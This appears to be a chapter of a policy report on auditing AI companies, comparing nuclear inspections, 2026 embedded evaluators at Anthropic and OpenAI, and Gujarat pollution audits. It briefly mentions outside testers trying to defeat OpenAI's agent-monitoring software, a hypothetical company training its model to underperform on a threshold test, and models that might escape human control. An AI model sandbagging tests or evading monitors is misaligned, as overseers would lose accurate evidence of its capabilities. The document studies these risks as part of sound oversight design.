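Beijing may also lack a comparable penalty. The American threat worked because Chinese companies wanted access to American investors, and Washington could take it away. If Pellworth sells nothing in China and raises no money there, Chinese officials have little to withhold from it. They could still bargain with the American government, for example by refusing American inspectors access to Chinese AI companies. The two sides would then be exchanging access, which is how nuclear rivals came to inspect each other.

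## Nuclear inspectors from rival states

Argentina and Brazil both built secret uranium plants under military rule, and since the early 1990s each has sent inspectors into the other's nuclear sites. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's officers examine missiles at working military bases. In both cases a rival got regular access to closely guarded sites, and the inspectors mostly checked things they could count, weigh or measure.

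### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina founded the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in July 1991 to check that neither diverts nuclear material to bombs. Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine ones. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), each government nominates its own inspectors, and a commission with two members from each country appoints them. The inspectors have ordinary jobs in their own country's nuclear industry, and the agency calls them in for particular missions. In 2024 it used 28 of its 47 Argentine inspectors and 27 of its 53 Brazilian inspectors.

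An Argentine inspector who finds a problem at a Brazilian plant reports it to ABACC's headquarters in Rio de Janeiro, where six Argentine and six Brazilian officials plan the inspections and evaluate the results. The negotiators had first planned for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other country. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history of the agency based on archives and interviews, explains that they dropped this plan because an anomaly found by one government's own staff could itself start a conflict. A joint agency can ask for a recount before either government has to accuse the other.

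For *ABACC to the future*, Dunlap (2022) interviewed two ABACC directors, who saw an advantage in using working engineers as inspectors because they know the technology at each site in detail. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the worldwide body, may not. The same knowledge would help ABACC's inspectors recognise a trade secret worth stealing.

| ABACC's work in 2024 | In Argentina | In Brazil |
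|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 |
| of which unannounced | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check a plant's design | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 |

Brazil's total was unusually high because inspectors had to be at one power station almost continuously while it moved used fuel into dry storage. In 2025 ABACC carried out 119 inspections, slightly more than the year before.

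The arrangement is cheap. Dunlap puts its budget at about $5 million a year, split equally between the two countries. That works out to about $29,000 for each of the 173 inspections and design visits in 2024, including the agency's offices, cameras and training. The cost may be higher if the inspectors' regular employers keep paying them while they are away.

### What the inspectors measure

Each plant's operator declares how much nuclear material it holds, and ABACC checks the declaration. Inspectors count and weigh containers, measure the radiation coming through their walls to estimate what is inside, and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits they rely on cameras and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. In 2024 they made 1,581 measurements with portable instruments, took 49 samples of nuclear material and applied 1,265 seals.

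The central calculation resembles a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg. It should then hold 1,020 kg. If inspectors find 1,018 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. The cause may be theft, dust in the pipes or an error in the scales, so inspectors compare the gap with the error they expect from their instruments. If that error is about 3 kg, a gap of 2 kg means little, but a gap of 20 kg would need an explanation. Argentine and Brazilian inspectors who distrust each other can still check these figures by weighing the same containers on the same scales.

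The method works much less well for material that nobody declared. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the IAEA's older system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. The IAEA later introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives its inspectors wider access, but neither Argentina nor Brazil has accepted it. ABACC found no evidence of a breach in 2024, but this is less reassuring about plants it doesn't know of than about the 75 or so it visits.

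### Two agencies at the same plants

The IAEA has also inspected these plants since 1994, under an agreement between the two countries and the two agencies. Neither agency can veto the other's finding. The agreement's text, published by the United Nations, requires the IAEA to make its own measurements and observations, but also to take account of the technical effectiveness of the two countries' system. NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, lists the principles for applying the agreement: the agencies should reach independent conclusions, avoid unnecessary duplication and protect technological secrets.

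At first the IAEA's inspectors doubted that ABACC could do serious technical work. Marco Marzo, ABACC's secretary, recalled that it took three years to persuade them. Today the two agencies carry out most of their inspections together, so a plant's staff usually deal with one visit instead of two. They also share equipment. ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries in 2024. In 2004 the IAEA adopted ABACC's software for checking a plant's records, and both agencies have used it or its successor since.

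Sharing equipment saves ABACC and the IAEA money, but someone who fed false pictures to a shared camera would deceive both agencies at once. Brundage and colleagues' rule against shared dependencies in the highest level of AI audit is meant to prevent this kind of failure.

Marzo (2025), in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, thinks the agencies still duplicate too much work. He puts the IAEA's regular inspection budget at about €150 million. About 37 percent of the IAEA's inspection spending concerns countries that ABACC or Euratom, the European equivalent, already inspects. He complains that the IAEA has never seriously discussed how to use the regional agencies' findings and has ignored studies on how to test them statistically.

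He runs one of the agencies the IAEA would rely on, and the IAEA has a good reason to hesitate. In the 1980s some American and European observers feared that Argentina and Brazil were becoming close enough to build a bomb together. If they had, their inspections of each other would have reassured nobody else. Two states check each other only while they remain rivals, so a third inspector protects outsiders if the rivalry ends.

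### The hidden centrifuges at Resende

In April 2004, IAEA inspectors visited a uranium enrichment plant that Brazil was building at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, and found that Brazil had covered much of the equipment. The plant uses centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that raise the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium needed for most reactor fuel and for uranium bombs. Brazil claimed that its design was up to 30 percent more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors could copy it if inspectors saw it. Brazil offered instead to let the inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, according to the Arms Control Association.

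Those tests can show whether a plant's uranium is accounted for without inspectors seeing the centrifuges. Suppose 1,000 kg of natural uranium goes in, containing 7.1 kg of uranium-235. If the plant produces 111 kg of fuel-grade uranium containing 4.4 kg of uranium-235, and 889 kg of waste containing 2.7 kg, then both the total uranium and the uranium-235 balance.

But they would also balance if the operators fed in and removed undeclared uranium through hidden pipes. To rule that out, inspectors need to see where material can enter and leave the machines. In October Brazil let them view the pipes and valves but kept other parts behind panels. A month later the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle. He said it would allow credible inspections while protecting commercially sensitive information, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil,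 IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Brazil opened the plant in May 2006.

ABACC had been easier to satisfy. In April 2004 Brazil's foreign ministry said that ABACC had already accepted the proposed procedures, according to the public news service EBC (2004). The Argentine inspectors may have needed to see less because they knew Brazil's programme well. Or Argentina, which had its own enrichment plant, may not have wanted to set a precedent for intrusive inspections. Either way, the case shows that a rival is not always the stricter inspector.

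The panels also left open the question of who had designed the machines. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* describes persistent rumours that Brazil was hiding a foreign design it had obtained covertly, possibly from Germany or Pakistan. Panels that protected legitimate secrets could also hide an embarrassing one. The IAEA accepted this because its job was to track the uranium, which it could do without knowing where the design came from.

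### Whether trust came first

The earliest proposals for inspection failed. In 1974 Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel, wrote on a memorandum that nuclear cooperation with Argentina would have to wait until the two countries settled other disputes, including one over the Itaipu dam. Three years later an American congressman, Paul Findley, suggested that Brazil and Argentina inspect each other. Argentina's foreign ministry liked the idea, but Brazilian officials dismissed it as one citizen's opinion.

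Relations then improved for reasons that had little to do with inspection. The governments settled the dam dispute in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Brazil quietly helped Argentina during its 1982 war with Britain. By 1985 both countries had civilian presidents, who set up a joint nuclear working group. The presidents visited each other's once-secret enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. According to Nuclear Engineering International, reciprocal inspections began with a declaration in November 1990.

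Scientists had kept in touch even while their governments quarrelled. In 1973 and 1974 the director of Argentina's Atucha power station, Jorge Cosentino, received Brazilian visitors and told them that cooperation would help answer foreign accusations about a bomb. In the mid-1980s a technical group began meeting monthly, alternating between the two countries. Sonia Fernández Moreno, one of the directors Dunlap interviewed, said that trust formed first among engineers and technicians and only later reached political leaders. Participants in a success may overstate their own role, but the archives show that the visits came years before the inspections.

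So some trust existed before the inspections, which then added to it. By 1991 both governments had also stopped wanting a bomb. Brazil had abandoned its covert weapons programme in the late 1980s, so the inspectors were confirming a decision its leaders had already made. This makes the case less encouraging for two governments that both still want to win a race. Fernández Moreno doubted that the model would work elsewhere, while her Brazilian colleague Orpet Peixoto thought parts of it could be used even in the Middle East.

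### Soviet officers in Utah, Americans in Votkinsk

Washington and Moscow started with much less goodwill. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and they destroyed 2,692 of them. Each government told the other how many missiles it had and where they were. Then, in what is called party-on-party inspection, each sent its own officials to check the other's declarations, with no joint agency in between.

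The treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. A team named the site it wanted to see only after landing at an agreed airport. Host-country escorts met the inspectors there and stayed with them throughout the visit. The hosts could examine the inspectors' equipment for hidden devices. If the inspectors wanted a photograph, an escort took it with an instant camera, and each side kept a print.

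Each side also watched one factory continuously. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes thirty American inspectors who lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and checked every truck that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a part that looked like part of the banned SS-20, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine at the gate. In March 1990 Soviet officials sent out several missiles unscanned because the two sides were still arguing about how the machine should operate. The governments settled the dispute within weeks, and the monitoring continued until 2001.

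### Counting warheads under covers

Inspectors also had to tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s at Soviet bases without opening the canisters. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so the patterns of neutrons coming through the canister wall were different. By measuring these patterns, the Americans learned which missile was inside but very little about how its warheads worked.

New START, a treaty that took effect in 2011, used an even simpler form of managed access. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts first stated how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile. The hosts opened its nose and covered each warhead, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes. They could use radiation detectors to confirm that any object the hosts called non-nuclear was.

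One missile out of dozens may seem a small sample, but the hosts didn't know in advance which one the inspectors would choose. If a fifth of the missiles carried undeclared warheads, a single random choice would catch the cheating with a probability of 20 percent, and ten independent choices would catch it with a probability of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

A government that cheated on one missile in a hundred would probably escape for years, but it would also gain very little.

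Baker finds that the strongest inspection systems of this kind have had no known major failures and detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. Nobody can count the violations that stayed secret, so the record may look better than it was. The systems also relied on satellites and radar, not just inspectors. In 2014, 13 years after inspections under the INF Treaty ended, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, based on evidence from American intelligence.

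### How the visits ended

INF inspections stopped in 2001 because the treaty provided for only 13 years of them. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew over the Russian missile.

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, after 328 visits. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. It said that Western sanctions and flight bans kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. The United States replied that Russian inspectors could still come, and in January 2023 it declared Russia in breach of the treaty. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. Inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

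The inspections ended because of a war that the treaty did not cover, and because each side had allowed inspections only in return for being able to inspect the other. Neither side had caught the other with too many warheads. A paired audit that depended on reciprocal access could stop in the same way, for example during a crisis over Taiwan, even if both AI companies had followed every rule.

### Eavesdropping through the UN in Iraq

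Iraq never agreed to an exchange of this kind. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its long-range missiles. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), searched for everything except the nuclear programme, which the IAEA handled. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and kept paying them.

UNSCOM needed help from intelligence agencies because Iraq was hiding evidence of its weapons programs. Iraq denied for four years that it had made biological weapons, then admitted it in 1995. American spy planes took photographs for the inspectors. From 1996, UNSCOM teams also carried radio scanners to overhear the Iraqi security units that moved files and equipment away before a search. The teams passed the recordings to friendly governments for decoding, so those governments could learn how Saddam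 Hussein's bodyguards communicated as well as where Iraq kept its documents.

In March 1999 the Washington Post, citing American government employees and documents, reported that American technicians had run a separate operation without telling UNSCOM. It said they had hidden equipment in the radio relays that sent pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras to Baghdad, and that this equipment had intercepted Iraqi military communications for almost three years. Scott Ritter, an American who had led many of the searches and resigned in 1998, also said that Washington had taken over the eavesdropping for its own purposes. In 2002 UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, said that the United States and other countries had pressed for information outside his mandate, including Saddam's movements.

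American officials acknowledged giving UNSCOM intelligence support but denied using it to undermine the Iraqi government. Ritter had quarrelled with his superiors and with Washington, but the accounts came from people in different positions, and Ekéus had little to gain by damaging the body he had led. At least one government very likely used the inspections to spy on matters unrelated to banned weapons.

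The effect on access is harder to isolate. Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, and it expelled the Americans among them in November 1997, more than a year before the newspaper reports. It also had weapons programmes to hide, so it would have obstructed honest inspectors too. UNSCOM left in December 1998, just before American and British planes bombed Iraq. The newspaper reports that followed made its return almost impossible, because governments that opposed the bombing could now say that Iraq's complaint had been true. UNSCOM never went back, and no UN weapons inspectors worked in Iraq again until November 2002.

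The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were employed and paid by the UN. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but would not give them information in return. These changes addressed the inspectors' loyalty but would not have exposed the hidden receivers, which had been installed without UNSCOM's knowledge. The American–Soviet rule that hosts may examine every instrument was better protection against such devices. Iraq, as a defeated country, was in a weak position to demand such a rule, but China or the United States could insist on one.

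### Who inspects whom

When a treaty has only two members, they usually inspect each other. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral treaties, 58 (95 percent) were party-on-party, compared with 53 percent of those in treaties with more members. International bodies carried out the rest. Some of these bodies were created by the treaty, and others already existed.

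A mechanism here is one type of check, so a treaty with ten types counts ten times. The 95 percent figure therefore describes far fewer than 61 separate decisions, and the same two governments, in Washington and Moscow, may have made many of them. The data come from a database of 128 agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026), so the 31 agreements are about a quarter of the total. Chennery and colleagues did the analysis in a two-day research sprint in April 2026. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the same data and report the same 95 percent, but they count 33 treaties and say the records run from 1959 to 2015.

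More importantly, the study measures how often states chose each type of inspector, not how well the inspectors did their job. Two nuclear powers may inspect each other only because neither would let anyone else near its missiles.

One smaller result supports the reasoning behind ABACC. International bodies were responsible for only 21 percent of mechanisms, but for 9 of the 13 that allowed challenge inspections, which a state can demand when it suspects another of cheating. A state may find an accusation easier to accept from a joint body than from a rival. But with only 13 cases, one or two treaties could account for the pattern.

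The two teams used the same data but made different recommendations. Chennery and colleagues recommend beginning with bilateral oversight of AI labs and preparing an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a purpose-built international body, because they expect an AI treaty to have many members.

### Counting uranium and judging AI

Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to inspect. Baker points out that they are fairly rare, they give off radiation, and getting them in a usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. An inspector who accounts for the material has therefore checked most of what matters. Parts of an AI company could be inspected in a similar way. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could count and check by serial number. Baker estimates that inspecting chips in data centres would cost about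 as much as the nuclear inspections states already accept, or less, provided that engineers develop secure ways to check what the chips are doing.

A chip count would not show whether a model is dangerous. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge a capability instead of detecting a substance. Suppose a Pellworth model gives partly correct instructions for growing a dangerous virus. An American inspector might think the missing steps make the instructions unusable, while a Chinese inspector might think a trained biologist could fill them in, and measuring again would not settle their disagreement.

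Governments could agree on a threshold in advance, such as treating a score above 60 percent on a particular test as dangerous. The inspectors would then only have to check the score. But Pellworth could train its model to do badly on that test, a problem that doesn't arise when inspectors weigh uranium. The test would also soon be out of date. The inspection rules in the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. Rival governments would have to renegotiate the threshold each time.

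## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks there examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They were among the first embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI has promised similar access. If governments ever set up a paired audit, they would probably add the second auditor, such as a Chinese auditor at Anthropic, to an arrangement like this one.

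### The offers of September 2026

Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that most outside assessments still relied on publicly available information and products. Developers that shared more usually did so under private contracts, and they could influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessors published.

In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, both said they would welcome outside evaluators with an employee's access. These evaluators can learn things that no test of a finished model would show. Suppose Pellworth gives a tester its new model a week before release, and the tester finds that it helps with cyberattacks. An embedded evaluator might also find that an engineer had reported the problem two months earlier and that a manager had overruled the engineer.

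The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and an institute founded by Miles Brundage, answered the offers with a letter listing its conditions. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the forum wanted evaluators to have the same access as a company's own assessors, contact with the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. Dozens of people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The forum's members would do some of this work, so they had an interest in good terms. Still, BCCI's collapse supports the condition on publishing, because the bank's depositors would have benefited from an auditor with a duty to publish its doubts.

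The forum also wanted each company to admit several evaluators with different perspectives and specialities. That is close to pairing, but a company could satisfy it by admitting two American evaluators.

Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep a pledge worded that way by hiring an American evaluator of its own choice.

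### Accenture, METR and SecureBio at Anthropic

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the work as attacking the models to find weaknesses, testing their safeguards, and assessing alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. That is far more than the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues expect the most thorough audits to cost, but the money is for building capacity, not paying for one audit.

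In October Anthropic announced similar access for METR. It also said it was working with SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, and was in early talks with several other organisations. Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can make METR remove sensitive information from its reports.

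METR had less freedom under its earlier contract, which let Anthropic block the whole review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under those terms. Anthropic didn't block the review or remove anything, and the reviewers say its comments led only to minor changes. But they had only the company's internal risk report to work from, so they could judge the report's reasoning but not check its facts.

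METR seems willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier risk report, explained how they differed, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could probably tolerate that criticism, so we can't infer from it what would happen if METR wanted to call a profitable model too dangerous to release.

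### Three weeks inside OpenAI

OpenAI plans to let outside groups test its models during training, and it has already let outsiders examine one of its internal safety systems. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to defeat the software that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents for bad behaviour.

The two testers found several new vulnerabilities, and neither answered to a rival government. They had the necessary skill and access, and OpenAI let them publish their findings. A Chinese auditor with less access would probably have found fewer vulnerabilities.

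### The dispute over publication

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people who described the negotiations to Reuters said both companies were asking for significant control over publication (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

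The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. As safeguards, they were discussing having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time.

Observers would protect secrets as escorts did at missile bases, but they could also discourage an engineer from telling an evaluator that a manager had ignored a warning. Evaluators could partly avoid this by interviewing staff privately and accepting observers only when handling the most sensitive files.

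The second safeguard would have few drawbacks if it only barred individuals from working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Applying it to whole organisations would make METR more dependent on whichever company it chose, and would rule out comparisons like METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could tell readers when the cuts were large.

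Anthropic's reply is hard to reconcile with METR's earlier contract. METR had worked with the company for about a year, yet Anthropic could have blocked the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published a week later. The company may have meant that it never used this power. But an evaluator who knows that a client can block a report may soften it without being asked.

Reuters' sources also said the talks were moving quickly. On 5 October both companies still wanted strict control, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic made its announcement about METR a week later.

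The fear of leaks is reasonable, since METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March thieves stole a key to public AI models and ran up a large bill, and in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. To limit the damage from any leak, METR lets only the researchers on a project know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name (METR, 2026, *How We Protect Confidential Information*).

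Such rules work when the evaluator's employer wants to keep the secret. If a Chinese auditor's superiors in Beijing ordered it to pass on what it had learned, the employer itself would be causing the leak. Pellworth would therefore have a much stronger reason to restrict the Chinese auditor than Anthropic has to restrict METR.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

The first big report under the new terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

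METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines many tests:

| METR's estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
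| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR also guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If AI is speeding up AI research this much, the next models could arrive too fast for safety work to keep up, so other governments have reason to care whether the estimate is right.

They can't check it, however, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made cuts, and describe the missing evidence in general terms, which is much better than if the cuts had not been disclosed. But METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

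In the pilot with four companies earlier that year, METR had reported almost no hidden evidence that mattered to its conclusions. The difference may come from the subject, because the best evidence of how fast a company's research is moving is also what its competitors most want. Reuters' sources said that companies' most valuable secrets often overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. If so, deeper access could improve auditors' conclusions but make them harder for readers to verify.

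On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic about the evidence cut from the report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

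A second auditor with full access could read the hidden evidence and tell its own government whether METR's interpretation was reasonable, without revealing the details. That is probably the best argument for pairing from the 2026 arrangements. But Anthropic refused to show this evidence to a parliamentary committee in a friendly country, so it would be very unlikely to show an auditor from China unless a government forced it to.

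### Four levels of assurance

Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would at least tell readers how much an audit can support:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some non-public information, and a good deal of trust in what the company supplies | How a particular AI system behaves |
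| 2 | More non-public information, with less trust in the company's statements | How well the company manages its risks more broadly |
| 3 | Continuous access, with still fewer assumptions | Whether the company's systems and practices as a whole support its claims |
| 4 | Continuous access, with evidence that would hold up even if the company were cheating | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important |

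Suppose Pellworth claims that its public model is the strongest it has trained. At level 1, an auditor could test the public model but would have to take the claim mostly on trust. At level 2, the auditor could interview engineers and compare the claim with records of how Pellworth used its chips. At level 3, the auditor could monitor chip use continuously. At level 4, the auditor would also have to rule out forged records and a secret data centre.

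In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the best existing practice. They recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and wanted the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. They thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons.

METR's autumn work at Anthropic seems to have had roughly level 2 access, but it covered one question and not the whole company. It was far from level 4 because METR's staff used equipment and data that Anthropic supplied. A company determined to cheat could have watched what they looked at or changed what they saw. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but Beijing would want an audit that ruled it out.

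Higher levels require auditors to see more secrets, and Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to protect them. A company could show its most sensitive files to a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. It could also have an AI model summarize the files for the auditors. In a paired audit, the American and Chinese auditors would then have to agree on which model to trust.

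### The company chooses and pays

Under Anthropic's own policy, evaluators should hold no shares in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with Accenture fits that policy poorly. Anthropic pays the firm directly, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), and Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture could survive without the contract, but the people who run its evaluation business may still want to keep a client that brings in so much work.

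Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, and that it was paying Accenture directly because neither existed yet.

METR depends on AI companies for the access it needs to study frontier AI. It took no payment for its work at Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Anthropic therefore can't threaten METR's income, but it can decline to invite METR back. A new funding system would help with Accenture's problem but do little about METR's.

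In DeAngelo's terms, the 2026 offers mainly raise the chance that an evaluator finds a fault. They do less to raise the chance that the evaluator reports it, because the company still decides who gets access, who is invited back and, in part, what they may publish.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the best experiment on auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes their two years of work with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Many factories there had to have a private auditor measure their air and water pollution every year, and each factory hired its own.

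The existing audits missed most violations. For particulates, such as soot and dust, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the legal limit, when 59 percent did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Even if every factory the auditors reported was over the limit, they caught only 7 of every 59 violators, or about 12 percent.

The researchers chose about half of the experiment's 473 factories at random for a new system. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, and a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover honest work. Independent technical staff then revisited a random sample of about one in five factories and repeated some of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

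Rechecking one factory in five at random deters cheating more than it may seem to, because if an auditor invents readings at ten factories, there is about an 89 percent chance that someone will recheck at least one of them. Randomly choosing which missiles to inspect deterred cheating under New START for the same reason.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one. The factories' emissions also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a moderate drop, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts.

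This is much stronger evidence than any of the joint-audit studies. Factories were assigned to the new system at random, so careful factories couldn't volunteer for it, and the researchers could compare each report with a physical measurement instead of relying on abnormal accruals.

However, the reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. If the second measurements caused most of the effect, a second AI auditor could be very valuable, even one from the same country. If random assignment and the central fund caused most of it, a second auditor chosen and paid by Pellworth would help little, and fixing the first auditor's incentives would be cheaper. The reforms may also depend on each other, since auditors have less to fear from a second measurement if the client they pleased will hire them again anyway.

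### Could the same reforms work without a foreign auditor?

An American version would be fairly easy to design. AI companies could pay into a fund, and a neutral body could assign evaluators at random and have a second team repeat some of their tests. Brundage and colleagues already propose a body like the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and a virologist can't replace a computer security expert. But even a random choice among three suitable teams would stop a company from picking the friendliest one.

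Judging AI is harder than measuring soot, though. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of auditing and verifying, partly because there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may also have learned to do well on the tests. Paying people for accuracy works only when someone can establish the right answer, and nobody can yet do that for METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

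Gujarat's regulator also had legal power over the factories. The factories had to admit the auditor, and the regulator could punish them for pollution. Even if an American fund paid METR, Anthropic could still deny METR access or remove its evidence. A law would have to address both access and removals, perhaps by letting a neutral official decide which removals are justified. The law could require access for an American evaluator without requiring it for a Chinese one.

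With such a law, these reforms could remove much of the companies' influence over their evaluators, and Americans would have good reason to trust the results more. Chinese officials would have less reason to, because an American body would still choose the evaluators and American law would still govern what they could publish. They might suspect Washington of protecting companies it needs in its competition with China. The Gujarat experiment didn't have to solve this problem, because the factories and the people breathing their smoke were under the same government.

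## Several evaluators testing the same AI model

In Gujarat, researchers could tell how much the auditors had hidden because a second team repeated some of the readings. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment at AI companies. The evidence on second evaluators in AI comes from joint tests by the American and British governments, three international exercises, an exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, and a small experiment in which four teams searched one model for a planted flaw. Only the four-team experiment shows clearly who found a problem and who missed it.

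### American and British government testers

In April 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes agreed to test advanced models together and to share research and model access, according to UK AISI, the British institute. That autumn they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, covering biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards against misuse.

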